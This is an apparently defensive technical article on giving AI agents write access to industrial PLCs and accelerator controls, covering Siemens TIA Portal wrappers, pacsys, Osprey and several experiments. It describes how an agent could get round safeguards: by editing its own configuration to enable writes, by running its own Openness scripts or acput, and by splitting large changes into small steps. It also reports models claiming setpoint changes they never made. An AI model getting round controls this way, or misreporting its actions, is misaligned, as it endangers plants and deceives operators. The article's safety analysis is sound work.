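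Neither check covers what the program does after it connects. For more control, a plant can use an Openness event that fires whenever a program tries to attach to TIA Portal. Siemens suggests writing a small Windows service that listens for this event and either admits only approved programs or admits everything and keeps a log. If the service doesn't approve the connection within ten seconds, TIA Portal refuses it. This would keep out an unknown tool server, but it couldn't allow a tool server's exports while blocking its downloads.

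### Who answers TIA Portal's questions

When an engineer downloads a program by hand, TIA Portal asks for any necessary decisions and a final confirmation before it affects the PLC, according to Packt's *Downloading to a PLC*. When a program downloads through Openness, TIA Portal puts similar questions to the program. In version 16, the process works as follows:

1. The program calls `Download`. It specifies the network connection, whether to load hardware settings, software or both, and two functions that will answer questions.
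2. TIA Portal compiles the project, since compilation is part of the download.
3. It calls the first function once for each open question. It may ask whether to stop the PLC, overwrite system data, or continue although the PLC differs from the project. If the PLC has a password, it asks for that too.
4. If the function leaves a necessary question unanswered, TIA Portal aborts the download. Otherwise it loads the program.
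5. It calls the second function, which can start the PLC again.

Siemens's sample code selects `StopAll` at the question about stopping and supplies the password from "a secure location". A developer who adapts the sample decides that the PLC may stop, perhaps months in advance and for plants they have never visited, and the engineer at the waterworks may not see the question.

The password is different from the other answers because the developer can't know it. If the plant leaves it out of the tool server's settings and has an engineer type it for each download, the PLC itself rejects any download that no engineer has authorized. Siemens makes the developer responsible for handling passwords safely, so it's worth checking where a given wrapper stores them. Version 20 also applies strict password rules when someone sets a PLC's access protection, according to Siemens' *Major changes for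 long-term stability in TIA Portal Openness V20*.

In version 16, Openness did not support downloads to PLCs with activated safety functions, which gave them extra protection. Siemens' *Readme* for version 20 still mentions restrictions for fail-safe systems. These restrictions wouldn't protect pump 3 if it runs on an ordinary PLC, and many PLCs that can cause flooding have no safety program.

A program can reserve TIA Portal for itself while it edits a project, and the engineer then sees a window with a Cancel button. Pressing Cancel only sets a flag, and the program has to check the flag and stop itself. Openness also lets a program group many edits into a single undo step, so a developer could let the engineer reverse everything a model has just changed in the project with one click.

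### Three wrappers, stage by stage

The developer heilingbrunner publishes a Visual Studio Code extension. The company feelautom sells T-IA Connect, and the Latvian company A4 Studio makes TiaCommander, which is free during its beta period.

| | heilingbrunner's extension | T-IA Connect | TiaCommander 3.42.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or export code | `TiaPull` and related tools | `get_block_details` | `blocks_read` |
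| Import or edit | `TiaPush` | `create_scl_block`, `import_scl_source` | `blocks_write` |
| Compile | Yes | `compile_device` | `compile_all` |
| Download | No tool described | Advertised | `download_to_device` |
| Go online | No tool described | Advertises access to PLC variables | `go_online`, plus live readings |
| Read-only setting | On by default | Advertises a lock on "critical routes" | None described |
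| Extra confirmation | A dialog before each import | None described | A fixed sentence in the call |

The extension by heilingbrunner separates reading from writing most clearly. According to Glama's *TIA-Portal MCP-Server*, setup includes a question about whether to allow write access to the project, with No as the default. Only answering Yes adds the `--allow-write` option to the configuration. `TiaPush` then shows a dialog with the choice "Yes, import", and it imports only files that git reports as changed, so an engineer can check the exact differences before answering.

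The printed sample configuration already contains `--allow-write`, so anyone who copies it gets write access, which is off by default. `TiaPushPreview` also needs the option, even though it only shows what an import would change. An engineer who only wants to preview the model's suggestions therefore has to enable the tool that imports them.

The configuration file is in the project's workspace folder, where a coding agent normally edits files. Unless the client application protects the file, the agent could add `--allow-write` itself and have write access after the next restart. The instructions for an older version, *TIA-Portal MCP-Server*, do not include this option and leave the list of settings empty, so its absence from an old copy's configuration does not show that write access is off. The older version was for TIA Portal V20, and Glama's *Change Log* (2025) dates the early releases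 to August and September 2025.

To load a program into a PLC through TiaCommander, a model must include in its call the text "I understand this will modify the PLC", which appears in the tool's description. This may prevent an accidental download, but the model can supply the confirmation without asking anyone, as it can with `confirm=true` in jsgorana's Ignition server.

The other defaults are fairly cautious. According to A4 Studio's *TiaCommander*, the program always compiles before a download, and by default it doesn't stop the PLC or reset the data blocks. But the call also has arguments for stopping and resetting, so if a download fails because the PLC is running, the model can send the call again with `stopModules` set to true.

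TiaCommander groups 230 actions into 19 tools, which makes approval by tool name risky. `download_upload` contains both `download_check`, a harmless check before a download, and `download_to_device`. An engineer who tires of approving the check and clicks "always allow" may also approve the download if the client application doesn't distinguish between actions. MCP's read-only label has the same limitation, since it applies to a whole tool.

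A4 Studio describes everything TiaCommander does before download as reversible, except for three confirmed actions. But its own list of actions also describes deleting a technology object, such as the settings for a motor axis, as "NOT reversible", because a new object starts from default values. Some smaller edits have better safeguards. To change one parameter of a technology object, the model must also state the current value, and TiaCommander rejects the change if that value is wrong. When a model overwrites a block, TiaCommander saves the old version first and restores it if the import fails. It wouldn't restore the old version if the new code worked but had the wrong speed limit, because the import would succeed.

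**Online access.** TiaCommander reads live values through a separate program that connects directly to the PLC and bypasses Openness, so removing an engineer from the Windows group would not necessarily end this access. The tool's actions are read-only, but it can also store encrypted PLC passwords and use them automatically for later connections.

The model can also enter values in a force table, a list of values that an engineer can impose on a PLC for testing. None of the listed actions applies the table to the PLC. But an engineer who later opens the table and starts forcing could send the model's values to the PLC, so the table needs to be checked first.

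### What compiling does not catch

Successful compilation doesn't show that generated code is safe, though sellers often present it as evidence of safety. The compiler catches errors such as a misspelled variable or text in place of a number, and compile errors block a download. But the compiler has no information about the pump the code controls, so it accepts 350.0 where the value should be 35.0.

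feelautom, in *T-IA Connect (Siemens TIA Portal)*, promises to connect language models to TIA Portal "safely" and describes one step as having "no AI hallucination". That step converts the model's output into the file format that TIA Portal imports. A conventional program does the conversion, so it should produce a correctly formatted file every time. In feelautom's own description, however, the language model designs the logic in the step before. If the model forgets that a pump must stop when its motor overheats, the converter will faithfully produce a well-formed block without that protection.

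In the seller's own example in *T-IA Connect*, an assistant writes a block for a conveyor belt, and a "Deploy to PLC" button appears below the code. A comment labels part of the code "Ramp Generator", which would raise the speed gradually, but the code below it sets the speed to 1500 in one step. The block has no ramp, though the drive may have its own. The block also receives the drive's data as an input, and a Siemens function block normally works on its own copy of an input, so the block's commands might never reach the drive. An experienced engineer's review is worth more than the compiler's approval here, because the engineer would probably notice both problems in a minute or two.

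feelautom advertises a compiled block less than 30 seconds after the request, and the whole process can run without opening a TIA Portal window. That's convenient for generating a first draft. If a company extends the same automated process to downloads, it has to add the review itself, because no window will appear in which an engineer might happen to notice the error. The seller also advertises a lock for writing and deleting. A buyer should test whether it covers MCP calls as well as the product's web interface, and whether it is on by default.

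T-IA Connect has tools for PLCSim Advanced, Siemens's simulated PLC, that could catch errors a compiler misses. A test could send the simulated pump a setpoint of 400 and check that the output stays at 35. But the person who writes the test has to know the limit. If the model writes both the program and the test, it may use the wrong limit, 350, in both.

### Siemens's own agent and other makes of PLC

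Siemens launched its own engineering agent in 2026. Before connecting it to a live project, a plant should ask which of the five stages the agent can complete without an engineer's approval, and whether an administrator can turn off each of those stages.

Other manufacturers' engineering tools also have programming interfaces. Rockwell Automation has the Logix Designer SDK, Beckhoff has the TwinCAT Automation Interface, and CODESYS, whose software many smaller PLC makers use, has a scripting interface. Glama's *TiaCommander* links to a related tool server, TwinCat-MCP. Siemens's Windows group doesn't apply to these products, so a plant with several makes of PLC has to find the corresponding permission for each one.

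### A documentation assistant with an engineer's rights

Suppose the waterworks wants a model to write plain descriptions of its PLC programs, because the engineer who wrote them is about to retire. The model only needs to export code. An administrator installs heilingbrunner's extension, leaves write access off, and adds the engineer's Windows account to the "Siemens TIA Openness" group. The first time the extension connects, the engineer chooses "always allow".

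From then on, the account has the same Openness right as one that imports and downloads programs every day. If a colleague later adds `--allow-write`, the administrator doesn't have to grant anything. The whitelist entry should also remain valid, because the option is in a configuration file and the program file hasn't changed. The documentation assistant can then edit the pump's program without either of TIA Portal's checks detecting a change, and the only new obstacle is the dialog before each import.

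Choosing a wrapper with fewer tools offers only limited protection. Glama's *Genius Automation MCP Server* describes a community edition that reads tags, lists blocks, shows the project's structure and compiles. NuGet's *TiaMcpServer 2.0.0* lists 42 tools, including block imports and "guarded" changes to tags. Both connect through Openness, so an engineer can switch from the first to the second without a new right, although TIA Portal may show its connection prompt again.

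A coding agent that can run commands may not need a wrapper, just as it could bypass the read-only PI connector. It can write its own Openness program and run it under the engineer's account. *tia-plc-operations*, a set of instructions for coding agents, covers this kind of program, including downloads and online control. A4 Studio recommends using TiaCommander with Desktop Commander, which gives a model access to the terminal and files across the computer. With both installed, the model would still have a way to download if the download tool were removed from the list. The connection prompt could still stop a newly written program if the engineer reads the prompt instead of clicking through it.

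The plant can avoid most of this by keeping the assistant away from TIA Portal. Siemens describes a setup in which two computers exchange program data as files. At the waterworks, a short script on the first computer could export the blocks every night under its own Windows account, which belongs to the Openness group. The model would run on the second computer, under an account outside that group, and receive only the exported files. It could still write a wrong description, or a dangerous suggestion that somebody later copies into the project. But it couldn't import the suggestion itself, even if someone turned on another option in its configuration.

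## An accelerator tool server that denies writes by default

The Python library pacsys (also written PACSys) is for the particle accelerators at Fermilab, the US national laboratory for particle physics. It comes with a tool server that refuses every write until someone lists the devices a model may change. The server also checks whether the number a model sends makes sense for the equipment, which few tool servers do.

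The library connects to ACNET, Fermilab's control system. ACNET dates from the early 1980s and links thousands of devices, including power supplies, vacuum systems and safety interlocks, according to *Bridging the Gap Between Modern UX Design and Particle Accelerator Control Room* (2025). Fermilab is gradually introducing EPICS, a control system that many laboratories use. ACNET will run alongside EPICS until the laboratory has upgraded every area, according to *Accelerator Complex Evolution at Fermilab* (2026).

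### Three tools and no named maintainer

PACSys' *MCP Server* describes three tools. `read_device` returns a device's value, unit and time of measurement. `write_device` sends a device a new value. `device_info` looks up a device in a database and returns its description, units, minimum and maximum, along with commands such as "Turn off".

The tool server appears in the feature list for PACSys 0.3.0 but not in the one for version 0.2.1. The package page names no maintainer. The documentation is published under the name "fast-iota", and FAST/IOTA is an accelerator test facility at Fermilab, so the developers probably work there, though that doesn't make pacsys an official Fermilab product. Ecosyste.ms' *acsys-python* describes a separate Python library for the same control system, and that library's owner has a Fermilab internet domain.

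The documentation contains no report of a model changing real equipment through pacsys. Fermilab plans to try AI tools at FAST/IOTA, but its April article (Fermilab, 2026) describes that work as early-stage and doesn't mention pacsys. The sample settings allow writes to two devices, one of which, `Z:ACLTST`, appears from its name to be for testing. But the default network address is Fermilab's own, so a user with the right login would probably reach the live control system rather than a simulator.

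### Five checks on one write

Suppose a physicist asks Claude Code to change the current in a magnet. The request meets these checks in order:

1. Claude Code shows the physicist the call and asks for approval.
2. The tool server checks whether the magnet is on its list of writable devices.
3. It checks whether the value is within the magnet's permitted range.
4. It checks whether the value differs too much from the last one written, or changes too fast.
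5. It sends the write under the physicist's Kerberos login, and ACNET checks whether that login may change the magnet.

Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, describe a tool server for X-ray instruments that also leaves approval to the client application. They think approval belongs in the client because the operator works there, but they warn that a client without an approval prompt will move hardware without review.

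The tool server then runs its own checks and stops at the first refusal. Only the device list can permit a write, and according to PACSys' *Supervised Mode*, the other policies can only restrict writes that the list has approved. If an administrator sets a range but forgets the device list, the server refuses every write. In jsgorana's server for Ignition, by contrast, an empty list of permitted tags allows writes to any tag once writes are on.

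The device list accepts wildcards, which can weaken this protection. An entry of `M:*` permits writes to every device whose name begins with `M:`, including devices that Fermilab adds later.

Kerberos is a login system that gives a user a temporary electronic ticket as proof of identity. Reading does not require a ticket, but if the configuration lists writable devices and the user has no ticket, the tool server does not start. The physicist therefore learns of the problem immediately instead of halfway through a measurement.

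A ticket alone doesn't give a user write access to every device. PACSys explains that a user's roles correspond to ACNET "console classes", which determine the devices that user can write to. As with an OPC UA account, this check happens outside the tool server, so a laboratory can give the model's login a much narrower role than the physicist normally has.

If all five checks pass, the model receives `"ok": true` and the device's name. The documented reply doesn't include a new reading, although the library can read a device back after a write and check the result.

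### A worked example

Suppose the administrator permits writes to a magnet, with a range of 0 to 50 amperes and a maximum step of 2 amperes. These limits are invented. The last value written through the tool server was 30, and the model now sends three requests:

| Request | Within 0 to 50? | Step from the last written value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.5 A | Yes | 1.5 A | Written |
| 55 A | No | Not checked | Refused for its range |
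| 40 A | Yes | 8.5 A | Refused for its step |

The step in the last row is 8.5 and not 10, because the first request has already moved the magnet to 31.5.

The model can still reach 40 or 50 amperes by taking smaller steps. Ten writes that each raise the current by at most 2 amperes are enough to go from 31.5 to 50. This takes half a minute if each call takes three seconds and the client application approves the calls automatically. Models often try again after a refusal, so splitting a large change into small ones would be a natural next attempt.

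With a rate limit of 0.1 amperes per second, the same 18.5-ampere climb would take about three minutes, which gives an operator time to notice. But a rate limit shouldn't replace the step limit, because the server measures the rate from the time of the last write. After a five-minute pause, the same rate limit would presumably allow a jump of 30 amperes at once.

Only the range limits how far repeated writes can move a setting, and the sample configuration omits it for one of its two devices. `Z:CUBE_Z` has a maximum step of 10 units and a maximum rate of 2 units per second, but no range. A model could raise the setting by 10 units every five seconds, or 7,200 units in an hour, unless ACNET or the device stopped it.

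### Where the step limit loses track

The step limit compares each request with the last value the tool server wrote, not with the device's actual setting. Suppose the model has set the magnet current to 31.5 amperes and an operator then lowers it to 10 from the control room. The server allows a request for 33 because it calculates a step of 1.5, although the current rises by 23 amperes. A failed write causes a similar error, because the server stores the value it tried to send.

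The first write to any device passes the step check because the server has no earlier write to compare it with. By default, Claude Code starts the tool server itself, so each new session probably begins with an empty history and allows one jump of any size within the range. Two simultaneous sessions would also keep separate histories. A developer could fix most of this by having the server read the device's current setting before each write.

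The range check also has a gap, because it lets non-numeric values through and `write_device` accepts text and lists as well as numbers. Before relying on the range, an administrator should try sending "55" as text, 55 inside a list, and a command such as "OFF" to a harmless device.

The optional audit log, which the sample configuration leaves off, records permitted and refused requests. In the documented format, each entry contains the time, the device and the decision, but not the value of a successful write. The library can save complete requests in a second file. Without that file, an investigator could see that the model wrote to the magnet ten times but not which currents it sent.

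### Writing without the tool server

All three policies run inside the tool server, so a coding agent that can run commands could bypass them, as it could bypass the read-only PI connector. The library installs a command, `acput`, that writes to a device using the user's Kerberos ticket. ACNET would check the physicist's rights, but nothing would check the step. An agent with access to the configuration file could also loosen the limits there.

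A laboratory can close both routes by moving the policies and the ticket to another computer. The library's supervised mode does roughly this, using a separate server that holds the connection to ACNET and applies the policies to every program that connects to it. The physicist's computer then needs no ticket. By default, though, this server accepts connections from other machines without a password. Anyone who can reach it could write to the permitted devices, so the administrator should set the optional token that the server can require for writes.

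### How Osprey approves and limits writes

Osprey, a framework from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has a much better record of use on real accelerators. It began at the laboratory's Advanced Light Source, which supplies X-rays to more than 40 experimental stations. An interruption of the beam there usually means at least 30 minutes of lost time.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that Osprey ran from one written request. The model looked up how far a set of adjustable magnets had moved in the previous three days. It then wrote a script that moved each magnet through that range and back while measuring the beam's size at 30 points in each direction. Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours. The laboratory had configured the system to require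 an operator's approval for all write access.

The operator apparently approved the script as a whole, so one approval covered about 60 changes to each magnet. With pacsys, every change would be a separate tool call with its own prompt. A script is harder to check than a single write, as on Ignition, but the operator can see the entire sequence at once.

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes the original version of the system, in which an operator could change the approval settings during a session by typing a short command. Osprey's developers have since rebuilt it around an ordinary coding agent. Its *Architecture Overview* lists three approval settings for each tool: always ask, skip the question, and "selective", which leaves Claude to decide whether a person needs to see its request, even when the request is to write.

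*Status of Osprey* (Hellert, Martino and colleagues) describes the newer safety checks. Software screens the model's code for risky patterns, an operator approves the action, and Osprey then checks the action against a list of permitted channels (single values in the control system) and the limits for each channel. The limits come from the facility's safety database. This is an advantage over pacsys, where someone types the limits into a separate file and must remember to update them when the equipment changes.

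According to the paper, no single misconfiguration can give the model unchecked access to the machine, but the documentation makes this less certain. A switch that turns off all writes applies to both single writes and scripts, but the check on minimum, maximum and step size applies only to single writes. One diagram suggests that the software closest to the equipment checks the limits again. A facility that allows scripts should test this by running a script that sends an out-of-range value to a test channel.

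Seven US accelerator facilities had deployed Osprey by May 2026, though ATAP News' *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team* puts the number at eight. Much of the documented use is read-only. At Fermilab, Osprey compared old logbook entries with live ACNET readings and found that a past explanation for a fault didn't fit the machine's present configuration. Osprey's built-in connections don't include ACNET, so Fermilab presumably added its own connection, but no published source links that work to pacsys.

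Du and colleagues report that most of the Osprey deployment at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, is read-only, with writes limited to narrow measurement procedures. In one, the model chooses the settings for an existing measurement routine and starts it, but doesn't write the routine's control logic. This seems a sensible first step for any plant, because engineers can test the routine before a model uses it.

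### What a factory or waterworks could copy

The device list, ranges and step limits would work just as well in an OPC UA tool server. They would block the mistaken 400 Hz value that kukapay's wrapper would send.

The people and equipment around an accelerator are harder to copy than its tool server. Expert operators watch the machine, and large accelerators have separate protection systems that switch off the beam when something goes wrong, which removes most of the danger. A small waterworks may have nobody in the control room at night, and switching off its pumps can leave a town without water. Limits that are adequate at an accelerator may therefore be too loose for a waterworks.

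Many industrial processes also respond slowly. Suppose a change in chlorine dose takes 20 minutes to reach the sensor, and a model raises the dose by 0.1 milligrams per litre every minute because the sensor shows no change. By the time the first increase shows up, the dose has gone from 1 to 3 milligrams per litre, although every step was small. An engineer who knows the process should set the rate limit to suit its delay.

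Checking one device at a time also misses dangerous combinations. The waterworks might let a model set pump 3 between 20 and 45 Hz and the valve behind it anywhere from closed to fully open. Each setting is harmless in some situations, but if the model closes the valve while the pump runs at 45 Hz, the water inside the pump heats up and can damage it. In an accelerator, several magnets can likewise each stay within their limits but together steer the beam into the wall of its pipe.

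A developer could replace the two write tools with a single tool that changes the flow by adjusting the pump and valve in a safe order. pacsys also lets programmers add their own policies, and one could read the valve's position before permitting a change to the pump. But an operator or a second model might close the valve just after that check. Du and colleagues note that Osprey doesn't yet coordinate agents that compete for the same equipment. Logic in the PLC that stops pump 3 whenever the valve is closed would protect the pump in all these cases, including operator error.

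## Experiments in which models write to real and simulated controllers

Permissions determine what a model can write to a controller. Researchers have begun to measure how often models write the wrong thing, using laboratory PLCs, simulated factories and at least one working plant.

### Function calls on a production line in 2024

In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) connected language models to a physical production system at the University of Stuttgart. The models chose from functions that the researchers had prepared for each part of the line, such as `conveyor_1_run('forward', 13)`, which runs a conveyor forward for 13 seconds. They did not write to individual nodes. Before each choice, a model received a time-stamped log of events, and it had to give a short reason with its command.

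The researchers scored the models on 100 recorded situations, each with one correct next command. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 81 right. It got all 68 routine cases right, where its instructions described the correct response, but only 13 of the 32 unexpected ones. After further training on the recorded cases, it scored 100%. The test apparently used the same cases, so this doesn't show that it could handle new ones.

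Xia and colleagues concluded that a model with less than 100% accuracy is not fully reliable for direct control. They suggested that it could propose actions for a person to approve.

### Fifty commands on a Siemens PLC

*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, 2025) gave models more direct access to a controller, a Siemens S7-1500 PLC set up with four variables: a motor speed, a temperature and two text fields. The models had three tools that worked through the PLC's OPC UA server. `read` returned a variable's value, `write` replaced it, and `adjust` changed it by an amount or a percentage. A model asked to reduce the temperature by 10% only has to pass "minus 10 percent" to `adjust`, and ordinary software does the arithmetic.

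GPT-5 Chat wrote 50 commands, which the researchers reviewed. Fifteen changed one variable, fifteen changed two, ten changed three and ten changed all four. The researchers gave each model the commands one after another and recorded all four variables after each command. A command counted as correct only if every affected variable changed correctly. A later command still counted as correct if its own change was right, even if an earlier mistake had left the motor at the wrong speed.

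GPT-5 mini carried out 49 of the 50 commands correctly (98%), and GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano each carried out 48 (96%). The open-weight models gpt-oss 20B and Qwen3 32B, which a plant can run on its own computers, each carried out 45 (90%).

Fifty commands give only a rough estimate of accuracy. An approximate 95% interval is 87% to 99% for 48 correct out of 50, and 79% to 96% for 45 out of 50. The intervals overlap, so the test doesn't establish whether GPT-5 is more accurate at this task than the open-weight models. Newer models have since superseded all five, so the percentages are a weak guide to what a plant would get today. The kinds of mistake the models made are more useful, because several depend on how the tools work.

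### Wrong signs, repeated calls and misread verbs

The five models failed 15 of their 250 commands. One failure combined two mistakes, so Hofmann and colleagues list 16 errors:

| Error | Number | Example command | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 9 | "Reduce speed by 10 and write 'Reset' in tf2" | GPT-5 raised the speed by 10 |
| Repeated execution | 3 | "Increase speed by 20 and set tf2 = 'Done'" | Qwen3 32B ran both tools twice and raised the speed by 40 |
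| Misread verb | 2 | "Drop motorspeed 5 and tf1 = 'Empty'" | GPT-5 nano set the speed to 5 |
| Wrong tool | 1 | "Adjust motorspeed to 30 and reduce temperature by 100" | gpt-oss 20B raised the speed by 30 |
| Question to the user | 1 | Command 48 | GPT-5 mini asked for confirmation |

In most of the wrong-sign errors, the model left out the minus sign when it called `adjust`. Range and step limits like those in pacsys would often allow this. If pump 3 runs at 35 Hz and an engineer asks the model to lower it by 5, omitting the minus sign raises it to 40 instead of lowering it to 30. Both values lie between 20 and 45 Hz, and both are 5 Hz from the current speed. An approval prompt would help if it showed the change from 35 to 40, but an engineer could easily overlook the missing sign if it only showed "5". A developer could also replace `adjust` with two tools, `increase` and `decrease`, that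 accept only positive numbers. The model could still choose the wrong tool, but the tool's name would make the mistake easier to see.

Running a tool twice also does more harm with `adjust`. When Qwen3 ran both tools twice, the second write to the text field changed nothing, while the second adjustment added another 20 to the speed. Hofmann and colleagues think the model probably misread the tool's result in the conversation history. A tool server could prevent this by numbering each request and executing it only once.

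GPT-5 mini's only "error" was to ask the user whether it had understood command 48, because the scoring rules counted any such question as a failure. Three of the other four models made incorrect changes on the same command. GPT-5 nano misread a verb, and both open-weight models got a sign wrong. The command was evidently easy to misunderstand, so asking was a sensible response. Counting only wrong changes would give GPT-5 mini a perfect score and bring the total to 14 out of 250, or 5.6%. A plant that chooses a model by the published accuracy would penalise models for checking unclear commands with the user, which it probably wants them to do.

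The experiment also put the machine's login details, the server's address and a list of variables in the model's instructions. If the model runs in the cloud, its provider receives the login. A user or a hidden instruction might also get the model to repeat it. Anyone who obtained the login could bypass the three tools. The model doesn't need it, because a tool server can keep the login in its own configuration, as mwieczorkiewicz's does.

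### One text variable that starts a machine

After the laboratory test, Hofmann and colleagues connected Qwen3-VL 8B, a small local model, to an industrial machine that spray-coats bundles of wires. A robot arm moves the spray nozzle along the bundle. Speech-recognition software converts the operator's speech to text, and the model chooses the tool calls and then composes a reply, which another program reads aloud. The accuracy test covered five other models and didn't include speech recognition, which could add errors by confusing similar-sounding numbers.

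Each process setting, such as the spraying pressure, has four OPC UA variables: the requested value, the current value, the minimum and the maximum, so the model can look up a limit before it changes a setting. A plant that copies this design should keep the model from changing the minimum and maximum, as with WinCC OA's range tool.

Another variable, `action`, holds text. If a client writes "Apply Coating" to it, the PLC sends a job number to the robot, which begins to spray. Writing "Wipe Nozzle" starts a cleaning sequence in the same way.

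When the operator says "Start the process, but with 20% higher speed", the model outputs two calls before it receives a result from either. The first raises the application speed by 20 percent, and the second writes "Apply Coating" to `action`. If the first call fails, the robot may start at the old speed unless the software that runs the calls stops after an error.

On the OPC UA server, `action` is a writable text variable, like the two text fields in the laboratory. Writing to `action` starts a robot, whereas the laboratory fields store labels, but an administrator comparing their access levels would see no difference. Blocking OPC UA method calls wouldn't prevent a client from starting the robot, because the client does so with an ordinary write.

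The waterworks could have a similar variable, `P3_Command`, where 1 starts pump 3, 2 stops it and 3 flushes the pipe. All three values are within the permitted range. If an administrator gives a model write access to this variable so that it can stop the pump in an emergency, the model can also start the pump while a technician is working on it. Variable names don't always show that they hold commands, so somebody who knows the PLC program has to check which variables trigger a sequence.

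OPC UA permissions apply to whole nodes. On the coating machine, an administrator can let the model change the speed but not write to `action`. Node permissions can't allow "Wipe Nozzle" and forbid "Apply Coating", because the model starts both by writing text to `action`. The tool server or the PLC would have to check that text. A machine builder could avoid the problem by giving each sequence its own node or method.

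### Do named skills narrow what a model can do?

A plant can offer a model only a machine's skills, such as drilling or inspecting a part, instead of raw nodes. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) offered the functions of a laboratory-scale manufacturing system as MCP tools. A general-purpose language model then planned and ran a multi-step process.

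*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* reports a larger test from October 2026, in which researchers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich simulated a small factory that put wooden blocks on plates. Six modules surrounded a hexagonal conveyor belt, and their skills included `Insert`, `Inspect` and `Deliver`. The model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, ran on a local computer, and a tool server translated each of its calls into an OPC UA method call.

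The researchers compared three ways to divide the work. In the first, a coordinating agent gave instructions to an agent for each module. In the second, the module agents sent messages to each other, and in the third, one agent controlled everything. Each arrangement attempted nine production tasks ten times, for 270 runs in all. All three were reliable on ordinary orders, and they differed mainly when the researchers introduced faults that triggered no alarm:

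| Arrangement | All nine tasks | One module has only defective blocks | A module reports success but inserts nothing | The belt reports success but the plate doesn't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | 87% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Agents that message each other | 93% | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| One agent | 93% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The results are impressive in one respect, because nobody had programmed the agents to handle the faults. In a run with defective blocks, for example, the single agent worked out that it should try the other assembly module. But the coordinating agent usually kept sending plates back and forth between assembly and inspection until time ran out. Even its two successful runs with defective blocks took 258 and 292 tool calls, when 18 would have been enough for an agent with information about the fault. This only wasted computing time in the simulation, but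 on real machines it would have wasted material and worn out parts.

Skills give a model fewer options than raw nodes do. With `Insert`, the model chooses a block and a position, but it can't set the gripper's speed or move it while another part is in the way, provided the machine's program handles those details correctly. The Munich system also hides any tool that makes no physical sense at that moment. For example, `Inspect` appears only after a plate has entered the inspection module.

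But one call may run a whole operation, and a skill's arguments can leave a model nearly as much freedom as a raw node does. The Stuttgart conveyor function accepts a duration, and a model could send 1,300 seconds instead of 13 unless the software behind the function sets a maximum. A list of valid skills also doesn't limit how often a model uses them, as the 292 calls show.

A plant that relies on skills to limit what a model can do should also permit the tool server's account to call the chosen methods but not to write values.

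### Refused writes on a working plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let models change setpoints on a real air-handling plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and several research groups use it daily. The model had to raise the dew point (a measure of humidity) in some runs and the temperature in others.

The model was allowed to change only one setpoint in each run. The researchers told it its goal but not which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to learn these limits from refusals. Every command went through a separate program, which checked the setpoint against the permitted list and the value against its range. The program also checked whether a person had recently changed something, and it limited the size of each step and the total change. After a permitted write, the program read the value back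 and recorded the result.

The models brought the humidity or temperature into the target range in 12 of 14 runs. They sent 61 commands to the checking program, which refused 25 of them:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| The run did not permit changes to that setpoint | 15 |
| The total change would have been too large | 9 |
| The step was too large | 1 |

These refusals don't show that the models disobeyed instructions, since nobody had told them which setpoint they could change. Eleven of the 15 commands for other setpoints followed the plant documentation's advice to adjust the chilled water together with the supply air. A model at the waterworks that has read about the link between pump 3 and the valve behind it may likewise try to move the valve when an engineer asks only for more flow. If the engineer wants the valve left alone, the tool server or the account has to prevent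 the write.

The models' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one temperature run, the model sent no commands for more than three hours but reported five changes, and for four of them it gave values it claimed to have read back. It noted twice that the setpoint had not changed, and both times attributed this to the plant.

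Joo and Kim used two models. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, between 24% and 68% of the factual claims in each run had no support in the data the model had received at that point. With OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's values each time before it answered, the range was 4% to 19%. Even with gpt-5.6-sol, an operator who wants to know whether the model changed a setpoint should therefore check the tool server's log or the PLC.

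### Permitted commands at the wrong moment

A command can be accurate and within every limit but still make things worse. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested this on a simulated chemical plant with 20 combinations of faults. The models could change setpoints within fixed ranges, reduce production, start a standby pump or request a few other operations, but could not bypass the plant's safety functions.

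Without a model, the plant shut down in 18 of the 20 cases. In one series of tests, three of the four models reduced this to seven, even without a further check on their commands. But in one case, a model lowered the target level of a leaking tank, which drained it faster. The leak began in minute 10 and the plant shut down around minute 23, whereas without a model it would have run until about minute 46.

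Having a second model review each command did not reliably prevent such mistakes. In another series of tests, shutdowns with GPT-5 nano rose from nine to eleven when a reviewer was added, partly because the reviewer rejected commands that could have helped. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

The simulation also paused while a model was deciding. In the slowest setup, a decision took 405 seconds on average. The plant shut down about seven minutes after the pump that returns liquid to the distillation column failed, so in real time a decision that slow would probably have come too late.

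Whether a command is safe often depends on information that isn't in its text. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", which is acceptable when a light curtain, a beam that detects people, is clear and dangerous when someone is standing in it. Four small models judged 15 commands, each paired with one safe and one unsafe machine state. A model received credit for a pair only if it judged both states correctly.

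The models got at most one of 15 pairs right when they received only the command, or the command and the safety rules. With the machine's state added, they got 13, 11, 4 and 0 right. A short conventional program that applied the same rules got all 15 right, but those rules also defined the correct answers, so its score shows only that it had enough information. Taukoor and colleagues point out that the Erlangen design has no safety check between the model and the PLC, although a developer could add one.

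### Errors too rare for fifty commands to reveal

A model that carried out all 50 commands correctly could still have an error rate of about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes fewer than one error in 10,000 commands, a plant would need about 30,000 test commands without an error. If the model at the waterworks carried out 200 commands a day, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean a wrong command every five days on average, but a test of 50 commands would show no errors about 95% of the time.

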